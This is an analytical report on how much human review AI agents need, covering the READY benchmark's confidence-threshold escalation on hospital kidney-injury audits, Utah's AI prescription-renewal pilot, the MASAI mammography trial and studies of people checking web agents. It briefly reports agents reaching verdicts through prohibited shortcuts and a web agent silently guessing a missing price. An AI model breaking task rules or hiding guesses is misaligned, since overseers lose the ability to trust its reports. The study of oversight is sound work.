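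The organisation runs the agent on cases with known answers and divides them into a development set and a held-out set. It chooses the policy using the development set, freezes it, and tests it on the held-out set. If the policy fails, the organisation can't adjust it and retest it on the same cases, because that would fit the policy to the test.

The READY team has tried this only with policies that act after the agent has finished. The agent states how confident it is in each result. If the confidence is at or above a threshold τ, the organisation accepts the result unread, and otherwise it escalates the case to a person. The reliability is then

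R(τ) = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the fraction of cases accepted, a is the fraction of accepted results that are right, and h is the fraction of escalated cases that are right after review. The review share is 1 − c. This is the remaining-error formula turned round, except that the reviewer no longer gets a random sample. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy for a given agent is the one with the smallest review share that still reaches Y.

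Since the threshold doesn't affect what the agent does, the team can run the agent once and try every threshold on the saved results. If a reviewer could interrupt the agent partway through, each policy would need its own runs.

### A limit on severe failures

R(π) counts every failure equally. An organisation that worries more about some failures can add a second condition:

ρ(L) ≤ B

L is the loss from each case, on a scale the organisation defines. ρ summarises these losses, and B is the highest value of ρ the organisation will tolerate. ρ can be the probability of a specified severe event or the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases (conditional value at risk).

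Suppose two policies each leave ten wrong results in 100 cases. Under the first, all ten cause a loss of 1. Under the second, eight cause a loss of 1 and two cause a loss of 20. Both policies are 90% reliable, but the average loss in the worst five cases is 1 under the first and 8.6 under the second. A limit of 5 on that average rules out the second policy, even if it costs less.

This limit must also hold on the held-out cases, with a margin for chance. The team estimates the margin by resampling the cases many times and recalculating the loss each time. The test is weak when there are few cases, since the worst 1% of 375 cases is only about four. If the cases can't support the claim, the team's rule is to report insufficient evidence and leave the limit unchanged. The hospital study used no such limit, so it counts a missed kidney injury and a false alarm as equally bad.

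### The kidney-injury audit

The hospital cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that many of the same researchers built. It applies 25 audit questions, written by clinicians, to 30 patients each. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan.

To answer it, the agent searches the record for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It first establishes the patient's baseline, preferably the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission. It then compares the baseline with every measurement in the 48 hours after the scan. A rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline, counts as injury. The agent returns one of four verdicts:

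| Verdict | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Yes | At least one measurement shows a large enough rise |
| No | At least two measurements, and none shows such a rise |
| Indeterminate, lack of data | For example, no baseline, no clear scan time or too few measurements |
| Indeterminate, medically ambiguous | For example, long-term dialysis, which makes the thresholds meaningless |

Suppose a patient's baseline is 1.0 mg/dL, and the level is 1.1 twelve hours after the scan and 1.4 after forty hours. The right verdict is yes, but an agent that overlooks the forty-hour measurement might answer no. If the threshold is 85% and the agent reports 80% confidence, a clinician sees the case and can correct it, but if the agent reports 95%, the hospital records the wrong verdict without review.

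An indeterminate verdict is different from an escalation. If the record held only the first measurement, "lack of data" would be the right answer, and the hospital could accept it without review.

### Sixteen systems on 750 cases

The READY team ran 16 systems, each a model with the software that lets it work as an agent, on all 750 cases. The team randomly split the cases into a development set and a held-out set of 375 each. It assumed that 90% of escalated cases would be right after review, so h was 0.9, but no clinician reviewed them.

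A policy qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. For example, the policy for GPT-5.4 accepted 228 of the 375 held-out audits, of which 178 (78%) were right. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as low as 73%. The team combines that pessimistic figure with the assumed reviewer:

0.608 × 0.731 + 0.392 × 0.90 = 0.797

The bound of 79.7% is above the 76% target, so the policy qualifies. This calculation treats the review share as fixed, although the paper's method is to let it vary from sample to sample. Letting it vary gives a bound of about 80%, so fixing it makes little difference here.

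These are the results for half of the systems at the 76% target:

| System | Accuracy alone, development cases | Review share, held-out cases | Reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% (fails) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
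| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only because a person reviewed every case. It used only five different confidence values, which left few possible thresholds, and none short of full review was strict enough on the development cases. GLM-5.2 needed the least review and reached 76% on the held-out cases, but by too small a margin to rule out luck. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't fix this, because the reviewer would see only 10.9% of the cases.

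### Confidence that separates right from wrong

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the development cases, yet GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. The team attributes this to Sonnet 5's confidence being a better guide to its mistakes. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong audit, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one 68% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% expected by chance.

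The published percentages imply these counts for the held-out audits:

| Held-out audits | Sonnet 5, right | GPT-5.4, right |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident eighth, roughly | 16 of 45 (36%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Other escalated audits | 45 of 66 (68%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |
| Accepted unread | 221 of 264 (84%) | 178 of 228 (78%) |
| All | 282 of 375 (75%) | 260 of 375 (69%) |

Reviewing one of Sonnet 5's least confident audits raises its chance of being right from 36% to the assumed 90%. Reviewing one of GPT-5.4's raises it from 60% to 90%, a gain little more than half as large. When an agent's confidence is uninformative, the reviewer spends much of their time on work that was already right.

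The two systems were equally accurate on the development cases, but Sonnet 5 was about six points more accurate on the held-out cases (last row). The READY team attributes the difference in review to the quality of the confidence signal and not to accuracy. That is fair for the thresholds, which the team chose using the development cases, but Sonnet 5's higher reliability on the held-out cases also reflects its higher accuracy there.

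A model whose confidence better predicts whether it is correct doesn't always need less review to meet a given reliability target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better predictor, but Qwen required a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen had no suitable confidence threshold near the target, so the team had to use one that gave far more reliability than required.

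### Why 12% review was not enough

A perfect reviewer who checked a random 12% of GPT-5.4's audits would lift 72.8% accuracy to 76%, since 0.728 + 0.12 × 0.272 is about 0.76. READY escalates the cases most likely to be wrong, so it ought to need even less. Changing one assumption at a time shows where the 39.2% comes from:

| Right after review | Cases reviewed | Reliability required on development cases | Review share |
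|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Random | 76% | 12% |
| 90% | Random | 76% | 19% |
| 90% | Least confident | 76% | 12.5% |
| 90% | Random | 81% | 48% |
| 90% | Least confident | 81% | 39.2% |
| 100% | Least confident | 81% | 27.2% |

The rows for random review are calculated from the 72.8%, and the others are READY's results on the held-out cases. The imperfect reviewer raises the share from 12% to 19%, and the confidence signal lowers it to 12.5%. Most of the increase comes from a safety margin, because the team required a policy to reach 81% on the development cases to qualify at 76%.

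The margin is needed because a threshold that just meets a target on one set of cases usually does so partly by luck. Across all 16 systems and 31 targets, 95% of the policies qualified with the margin and only 46% without it. GPT-5.4 needed some margin because its policy with 12.5% review reached 76% on the development cases but only 73.1% on the held-out cases, where the agent's own accuracy dropped to 69.3%. At that accuracy, even a perfect reviewer choosing cases at random would need to check 22% of them to reach 76%.

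Those five points require a lot of review because each extra review adds little. When the agent is right 70% of the time and the reviewer 90%, reviewing another 1% of cases raises reliability by only 0.2 points.

The margin turned out to be larger than necessary for GPT-5.4. The results imply that a threshold with 29.3% review would also have met the target. The team could have found that out only by looking at the held-out cases first, which would have invalidated the test. About ten percentage points of the 39.2% review rate therefore came from choosing the threshold without seeing those cases.

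The ten-point gap between the two systems depends on the same assumptions, and changing them can shrink it to 0.5 points or widen it to 27.2. Without the margin, Sonnet 5's policy escalates 12.0% of cases and GPT-5.4's escalates 12.5%. With the margin and a perfect reviewer, the shares are 25.6% and 27.2%. If only 80% of escalated cases are right after review, they are 41.6% and 68.8%.

### Errors the threshold misses

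A confidence threshold can't catch an error the agent is sure about. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe one in a blog post also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*. A patient with liver disease arrived confused, and the question was whether the record established a trigger for the confusion. Nobody had tested the fluid in the patient's abdomen for infection, so the right verdict was lack of data. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, some with 100% confidence. Rerunning an agent would seldom expose such errors, because the systems mostly repeated their own wrong answers.

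The READY team also tried a cruder rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to a person and applies the confidence threshold only to yes and no. It needed slightly fewer reviews on average across all targets and systems (48.9% against 53.0%), although the team had expected it to waste reviews. At the 76% target, it cut GPT-5.4's review share from 39.2% to 31.2% and Sonnet 5's from 29.6% to 21.1%, and both systems still met the target.

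The crude rule works because the agents' indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes and no verdicts. The team cautions that this may not hold in another hospital, and that the rule sets a minimum review share that no threshold can lower. They suggest that using both signals would work better than using either alone. That is probably the study's most useful lesson for a firm that already knows which kinds of output its agent gets wrong.

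Some correct verdicts also came from investigations that broke the benchmark's rules, for example by taking a prohibited shortcut. If these verdicts count as failures, the review share at 76% rises to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, and the gap between them halves. According to the paper's text, neither model is deployable under this definition, but both qualify in its table.

### The assumed reviewer

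The weakest part of the evidence is the assumption that 90% of escalated audits are right after clinician review, because it comes from neither a measurement nor a simulation of how clinicians behave. GPT-5.4's policy escalates 147 held-out audits, of which 65 are wrong. To reach 90%, a clinician who never makes a correct audit wrong would have to fix about 77% of the wrong ones. The team applies the same 90% whichever cases the policy escalates, although they acknowledge that a more selective policy may send the reviewer harder ones.

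The team states the assumption openly and reports how far it can fail. With its threshold unchanged, GPT-5.4's policy still qualifies as long as at least 80.5% of escalated cases are right after review. For Sonnet 5, the minimum is 67.7%. Both minimums leave fairly generous room for error, and a hospital can test whether its own reviewers meet them. The team lists measuring real reviewers as future work.

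A firm needn't wait for that, since it could use planted errors to replace the 90% with a figure for its own reviewers.

The reference verdicts were also partly set by AI. Three AI systems judged each case using the full criteria, and the majority verdict became the reference. They were unanimous on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, and clinicians decided the remaining 11. Two of the three systems used GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which were also among the models tested, so the reference may share some of their mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue report that the reference matched clinicians' judgement on 91% of the cases with a defined label, and that it agreed with each of two clinicians more closely than the two clinicians agreed with each other. This supports using the reference to compare systems, but differences of a point or two mean little because the reference verdicts are open to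 dispute.

### Is 76% a useful target?

A 76% target allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. The chosen policies did better than that on the held-out cases, but the GPT-5.4 policy left 50 errors among the 228 audits nobody would read, and the Sonnet 5 policy left 43 among 264. A hospital might accept these error rates when screening old records for patterns, but they would be hard to defend if each verdict affected a patient's care or a report to a regulator.

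The team leaves the choice of target to the organisation and uses 76% to demonstrate the method. Its main targets, 71%, 76% and 80%, are in the range that most of these systems could reach with less than full review. They aren't based on a hospital's estimate of how much error it can tolerate, so we can't tell from the study whether any of these agents is good enough for clinical use.

Raising the target soon removes the benefit of the agent. Xue, Chatrath and Zhu report in *Introducing READY*, the launch post, that every system needs full human review by a target of about 85%. This follows almost entirely from the assumptions. With the five-point margin, a policy must be right on 90% of the development cases to meet an 85% target. No system was right on 90% of the cases it kept, so the only way to reach that level was to send every case to the human reviewer, who is right 90% of the time.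 No policy could meet a 95% target.

### When the cases change

The held-out cases test the policy on new patients but not on new questions, because the random split put cases from the same 25 questions in both halves. All the records come from one academic medical centre.

The mix of cases is also artificial. Chatrath and colleagues deliberately balanced likely yes, no and indeterminate cases, and they caution that the resulting mix doesn't reflect how common each outcome is. The READY paper nevertheless describes the mix as natural.

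This matters because, across all systems, 86% of the agents' yes verdicts were right but only 66% of their no verdicts, while average stated confidence was 89% for both. If a fifth of a hospital's audits shifted from yes to no and those rates held, accuracy would fall by about four points. The threshold would flag hardly any more audits for review, since the agents would be just as confident as before.

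READY limits each result to the cases and agent version that produced it. Changing the agent, its tools or the case mix requires a new run and a new test, but changing the target or the assumed reviewer requires only a recalculation. READY also recommends continuous monitoring after deployment, but doesn't specify how to design it. Without monitoring, a hospital might not notice that its cases had changed enough to need a new test.

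### Scale AI's interest in the result

Scale AI benefits if companies conclude that they can't use ordinary benchmark scores to decide whether to deploy an agent. The launch post presents READY as the start of a series of industry benchmarks and includes a call for experts to write more of them. It also oversells the main comparison. Xue and colleagues cite the two systems with 72.8% and 72.5% accuracy to support the claim that identical scores can lead to "opposite deployment verdicts", but both systems qualified.

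The paper is more careful and reports results that weaken its case, including the crude rule that needed less review and the better confidence signal that led to more review. The testbed is open and runs on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The team wants someone independent of the contributor to validate each new benchmark. As of late August 2026, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue had released the benchmark's code but not yet the files linked to patient records, so outsiders could not repeat the hospital study in full.

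## Two medical services that set the amount of human review from evidence

READY's results depend on an assumed reviewer, but two medical services use real clinicians as reviewers. In Utah, physicians approve AI-prepared prescription renewals under an agreement that lets them check fewer as the pilot goes on. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, an AI risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Of the two, only MASAI has compared less human review with the usual amount.

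### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a telehealth company, charges $4 to renew a prescription a clinician has already written. Utah normally lets only licensed prescribers decide on renewals, but the state agreed to waive the rule for a year. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened to patients around the end of that year.

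The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. The AI may renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances and injectables.

To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug still works, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal looks appropriate, the amount of physician review depends on the phase of the pilot:

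| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Closest collaboration mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Approval before release |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | Sampled audit, with a review share of 100% |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Sampled audit |

HAIF's promotion rules are an untested proposal, whereas these phases are part of a signed contract.

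### 250 patients or 250 per drug class

Press reports describe a stricter first phase than the agreement does. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave the same figure. The agreement counts the first 250 patients in total, with no quota for any class. Doctronic may have chosen to do more than the agreement requires.

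A quota of 250 reviews for each of the nine classes would mean 2,250 reviews before release. The quota would matter most for smaller classes, such as the anti-clotting class, which has five of the 192 drugs. If patients requested every drug equally often, 250 renewals across all classes would include six or seven from that class. Seven renewals without an error would rule out only error rates above about 35%, while 250 would rule out rates above 1.2%.

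A quota per class still wouldn't separate a riskier drug from the others in its class. The cardiovascular class includes both amlodipine, a common blood pressure tablet, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that state officials later wanted to remove from the list.

### What reduces review and what restores it

According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before Phase 2 begins, so reaching 250 patients isn't enough to end Phase 1. The AI must prove safe in both phases before Phase 3.

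The agreement's measures for Phase 1 are how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. But it sets no passing threshold for any of these measures, so outsiders can't tell what result would be good enough. A high approval rate isn't clearly a good sign, since an AI that approved every request would have the highest rate possible.

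The state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but the agreement does not require an automatic return to an earlier phase if results get worse, as HAIF's demotion rule would.

In every phase, an individual case goes to a physician if:

- the dispensing record shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the request falls outside the guidelines, or the information conflicts;
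- the case is complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug;
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

These triggers can use only information the software has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a dispensing record doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings or hospital notes. A patient whose kidneys have weakened may not know it, and so can't tell the chatbot.

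The memo nevertheless recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their health records or take a free telehealth appointment, and let them refuse both. It argued that many ordinary renewals also happen without full records. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, and covering clinicians often approve refills with little individual review. The comparison is fair for access to records, but the memo concedes that a patient's recent history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

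The memo also proposed removing flecainide from the list and adding rules for other drugs. Patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, would be referred to a physician if they had a sign of bleeding or a planned procedure. They would also need a physician visit around day 90 and a review twice a year after that. Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

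Such rules match review to risk better than a count of patients, because they still apply after the first 250 patients and target a known danger. By November 2026 the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

### Agreement with physicians

Before launch, Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors.

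The 99.2% figure is weak support for automatic renewals because the visits were for urgent care, whereas the pilot renews long-term medicines. The two figures also imply that at least 91 patients had different diagnoses but treatment plans that counted as matching. Either the same treatment suited both diagnoses, or the test for a match was loose. The study also compared the AI's decisions only with those of clinicians and did not measure how patients fared.

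The first results from the pilot itself cover five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

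Second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first physician had questioned, so their review could raise the agreement rate from 91% to 97% but could not lower it. If they had also checked the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some. The 91% is therefore the better estimate of how often one physician agrees with the AI, although it comes from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians.

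The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Unnecessary escalations take up physicians' time and delay some patients, but they are a safer mistake than renewing a harmful drug.

In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the physicians and the AI both relied on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, a physician could agree with its recommendation and both could be wrong. The state has started an independent evaluation.

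### What the safety reports can support

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

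Doctronic has since claimed that there were no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post that relays an October investigation published by the broadcaster KUER, gives the number of cases behind such claims. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made from January to September, or at most 26%. Earlier in the year, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, but the two percentages may not be comparable, for example if many patients gave up before the AI reached a decision.

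Even 600 renewals without harm would support only the conclusion that the harm rate is below about 0.5%, and only if someone had followed every patient. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who fainted because a dose had become too strong might go to an emergency department and never contact the company.

Physicians also approved the renewals before release, so a good safety record would reflect the work of both the AI and the physicians. It wouldn't show how safe the AI would be once physicians stop checking first. To learn about patient outcomes, the state would need to compare these patients' hospital visits, side effects and missed doses with those of similar patients who renew in the usual way.

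### Objections and the state's reply

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

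State officials declined the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the concern about Phase 1 but not the one about later phases, when most renewals would go out without a physician seeing them. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected more precisely that agreement with reviewers doesn't by itself establish that the AI is safe to use independently.

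Changes to the software could weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been overly cautious. The earlier 91% agreement would not cover any renewals that the old system escalated and the tuned one approved.

### Status in late 2026

The pilot was apparently still in Phase 1 by autumn. Fierce Healthcare reported it in that phase after seven months, and in October Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, still reported that physicians were approving every renewal. The original agreement was due to end that month but allowed one extension of up to a year. In November, Nonalgorithmic described the service as open, presumably under an extension.

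The published results therefore come from approval before release, and the modes with lighter review are still only planned. Accounts of Phase 2 also differ. Fierce Healthcare describes review of a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal afterwards.

A small service would learn little from Phase 3's sample. With fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, a 10% check would cover about seven a month. If 1% of renewals were wrong, even a reviewer who caught every error in the sample would have only about a 7% chance of finding one in a given month.

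Utah has since used the same staged design for a service from Nolla Health that prescribes eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly after release, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. The lower numbers fit the lower risk of the drugs, but 100 prescriptions without an error would rule out only error rates above about 3%.

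### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. It measured cancers as well as agreement, and it had a comparison group, which the Utah pilot lacks.

From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. The analysis covers 105,915 women. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored the cancer risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1–9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see every score and, for scores of 8–10, marks on suspicious areas of the image.

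Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the cancers found between screenings in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. Together they give these results:

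| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 (1.46%) | 765 (1.45%) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

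Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same false-positive rate.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Counting these cancers comes closer to counting the remaining errors than measuring agreement does, although some of them grow only after the mammogram. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher, and the interval's upper limit, 18% higher, just meets that condition. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial doesn't show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

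The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may allow gentler treatment or save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help separate these possibilities.

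Finding harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Interval cancers are therefore the safer basis for comparing what the two methods missed.

### What MASAI cannot separate

Besides changing the number of readers, the AI showed radiologists a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The trial's registered plan also called for radiologists to recall women with the highest 1% of scores by default, except for obvious false positives. Any of these could explain the extra cancers detected, so the result reflects the combination and can't be attributed to routing alone.

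The lower workload clearly came from using one reader for most women, but it is less clear what offset the loss of the second reader. Separating the effect of the AI choosing the number of readers from the effect of its help with reading would require at least two more groups: one in which the AI chose the number of readers but showed them nothing, and one in which two radiologists read every image with the AI's help.

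The workload figure counts readings rather than the time they take, and it leaves out the further tests for the 83 additional women whom radiologists recalled. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one region, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A clinic with less experienced staff might lose more by dropping the second reader.

MASAI also provides little evidence about readiness scales for agents. Transpara classifies images of a single type and doesn't plan work, search records or send prescriptions. Nobody chose the collaboration mode by rating the screening task's complexity or compliance. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing two readers with one but provides no evidence for removing radiologists entirely.

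### Permission by class or routing by patient

Permission by drug class applies the same rule to every patient on the same kind of drug. It is easy to explain and enforce because a pharmacy can check whether a drug is on the list. It works well if errors depend mainly on the drug, but they often depend on the patient. For example, a blood pressure tablet that has been safe for years may become dangerous after a kidney problem.

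Routing by patient can direct physicians to that case. Suppose 1,000 people renew the same drug and 20 of the renewals are wrong. A random 10% check would include two of the errors on average. If a risk score placed 12 of the errors in the riskiest 10%, a physician who caught every error in those 100 renewals would correct 12 with the same amount of work. The other eight would go out unread, as happens in READY's confidence-based escalation when the agent is confident but wrong. A small random check of the remaining 900 renewals would show over time how many errors the score misses.

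MASAI guarded against such misses by having one radiologist read low-risk images. Its score also came from the image, so the software could flag a tumour that the woman hadn't noticed. Doctronic's routing relies partly on what patients report, so they have to mention any new symptom or medicine that the dispensing record lacks.

Utah's plan uses both methods. The drug list limits what the chatbot may renew, and the escalation triggers pick out individual patients. Using both is sensible because the list can exclude a drug whose risks the chatbot can't assess, and the triggers can catch a patient for whom a normally safe drug is wrong. The published results don't show how many harmful renewals either method prevents.

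The state could test this by randomly assigning eligible patients to physician approval or later review, then following both groups through pharmacy and hospital records. If serious harms were as rare as interval cancers, the trial might need to be as large as MASAI, and enrolling that many patients at the pilot's pace through September would take more than 130 years. A trial of more common outcomes, such as missed doses or side effects that require a change of treatment, could be far smaller.

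## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's errors

Many organisations rely on people to catch an agent's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Researchers can measure how well people catch errors by giving them outputs already known to be right or wrong.

### Adapting the agent's autonomy to the situation

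Most schemes fix one collaboration mode for each task, but an agent's autonomy can change during the task. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, compared fixed and changing autonomy in a computer game set in an office. A participant and a simulated robot sorted books, filed documents and answered the door for deliveries. Filing required both, because only the participant could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up labels.

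The 50 participants each played three eight-minute rounds under one of five conditions, ten people per condition. In four conditions, the robot's level of autonomy stayed fixed. When the robot hit a problem or detected something more urgent, at no autonomy it took no initiative; at low autonomy it asked the participant what to do; at moderate autonomy it suggested an action and waited for confirmation; and at high autonomy it acted and then told the participant.

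In the fifth condition, rules switched the robot between these levels based on its confidence, how serious a failure would be, what the participant seemed to be doing, whether the robot or the participant was better at the job, and whether the participant would have to change plans. For example, the robot brought a label if it was confident which colour the participant needed, and otherwise asked what to do.

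| Robot's autonomy | Average team score | Rated helpful (1–5) | Rated intelligent (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Low | 197.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| High | 210.9 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | 220.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

According to the abstract, teams did best with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. The adaptive robot's nine-point lead over the high-autonomy robot is equivalent to about two sorted books. The number of accepted deliveries was the only performance measure that differed significantly, and the high-autonomy and adaptive robots did about equally well on it. Participants rated the adaptive robot the most intelligent, but not the most helpful.

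For approval modes, a more important result is that participants answered only 27% of the low-autonomy robot's questions. Some said they missed its messages because they were busy with their own part of the job. A mode that depends on a person's answer can fail in the same way. But the participants weren't reviewing finished work, and the game gave them few ways to make a serious mistake. They could usually work around a wrong label with only a short delay, which isn't true of a wrong figure in a report to a regulator.

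### Earlier experiments on people working with AI

The broadest evidence is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Afroogh and colleagues cited it for the finding that, on average, a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two working alone.

Others sometimes overstate this result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as teams doing worse than "either alone". But suppose an officer is right 80% of the time, an agent 90%, and the two together 85%. The agent has improved the officer's work, even though the firm would make fewer errors using the agent alone.

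The combinations showed performance losses on tasks that involved making a decision and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Accepting or rejecting a finished report is a decision, so this is some evidence against approval before release. The combinations also tended to outperform both the person and the AI alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. However, the experiments predate current agents, and judging a single prediction from an older system differs from checking long work that an agent has researched and written.

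### Checking a web agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking an agent that operates a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent's interface, Magentic-UI, shows a log of the agent's steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants worked alongside the agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them worked out the right answer.

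In the last study, each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They saw four with the usual log and four with a redesigned interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was slightly higher with the redesigned interface, at 77% compared with 73%.

The published averages imply that this gain did not come from catching more errors. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. They wrongly rejected two of 24 correct answers with the usual log and none with the new interface. Judgements took just under four minutes on average with either interface. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the usual log.

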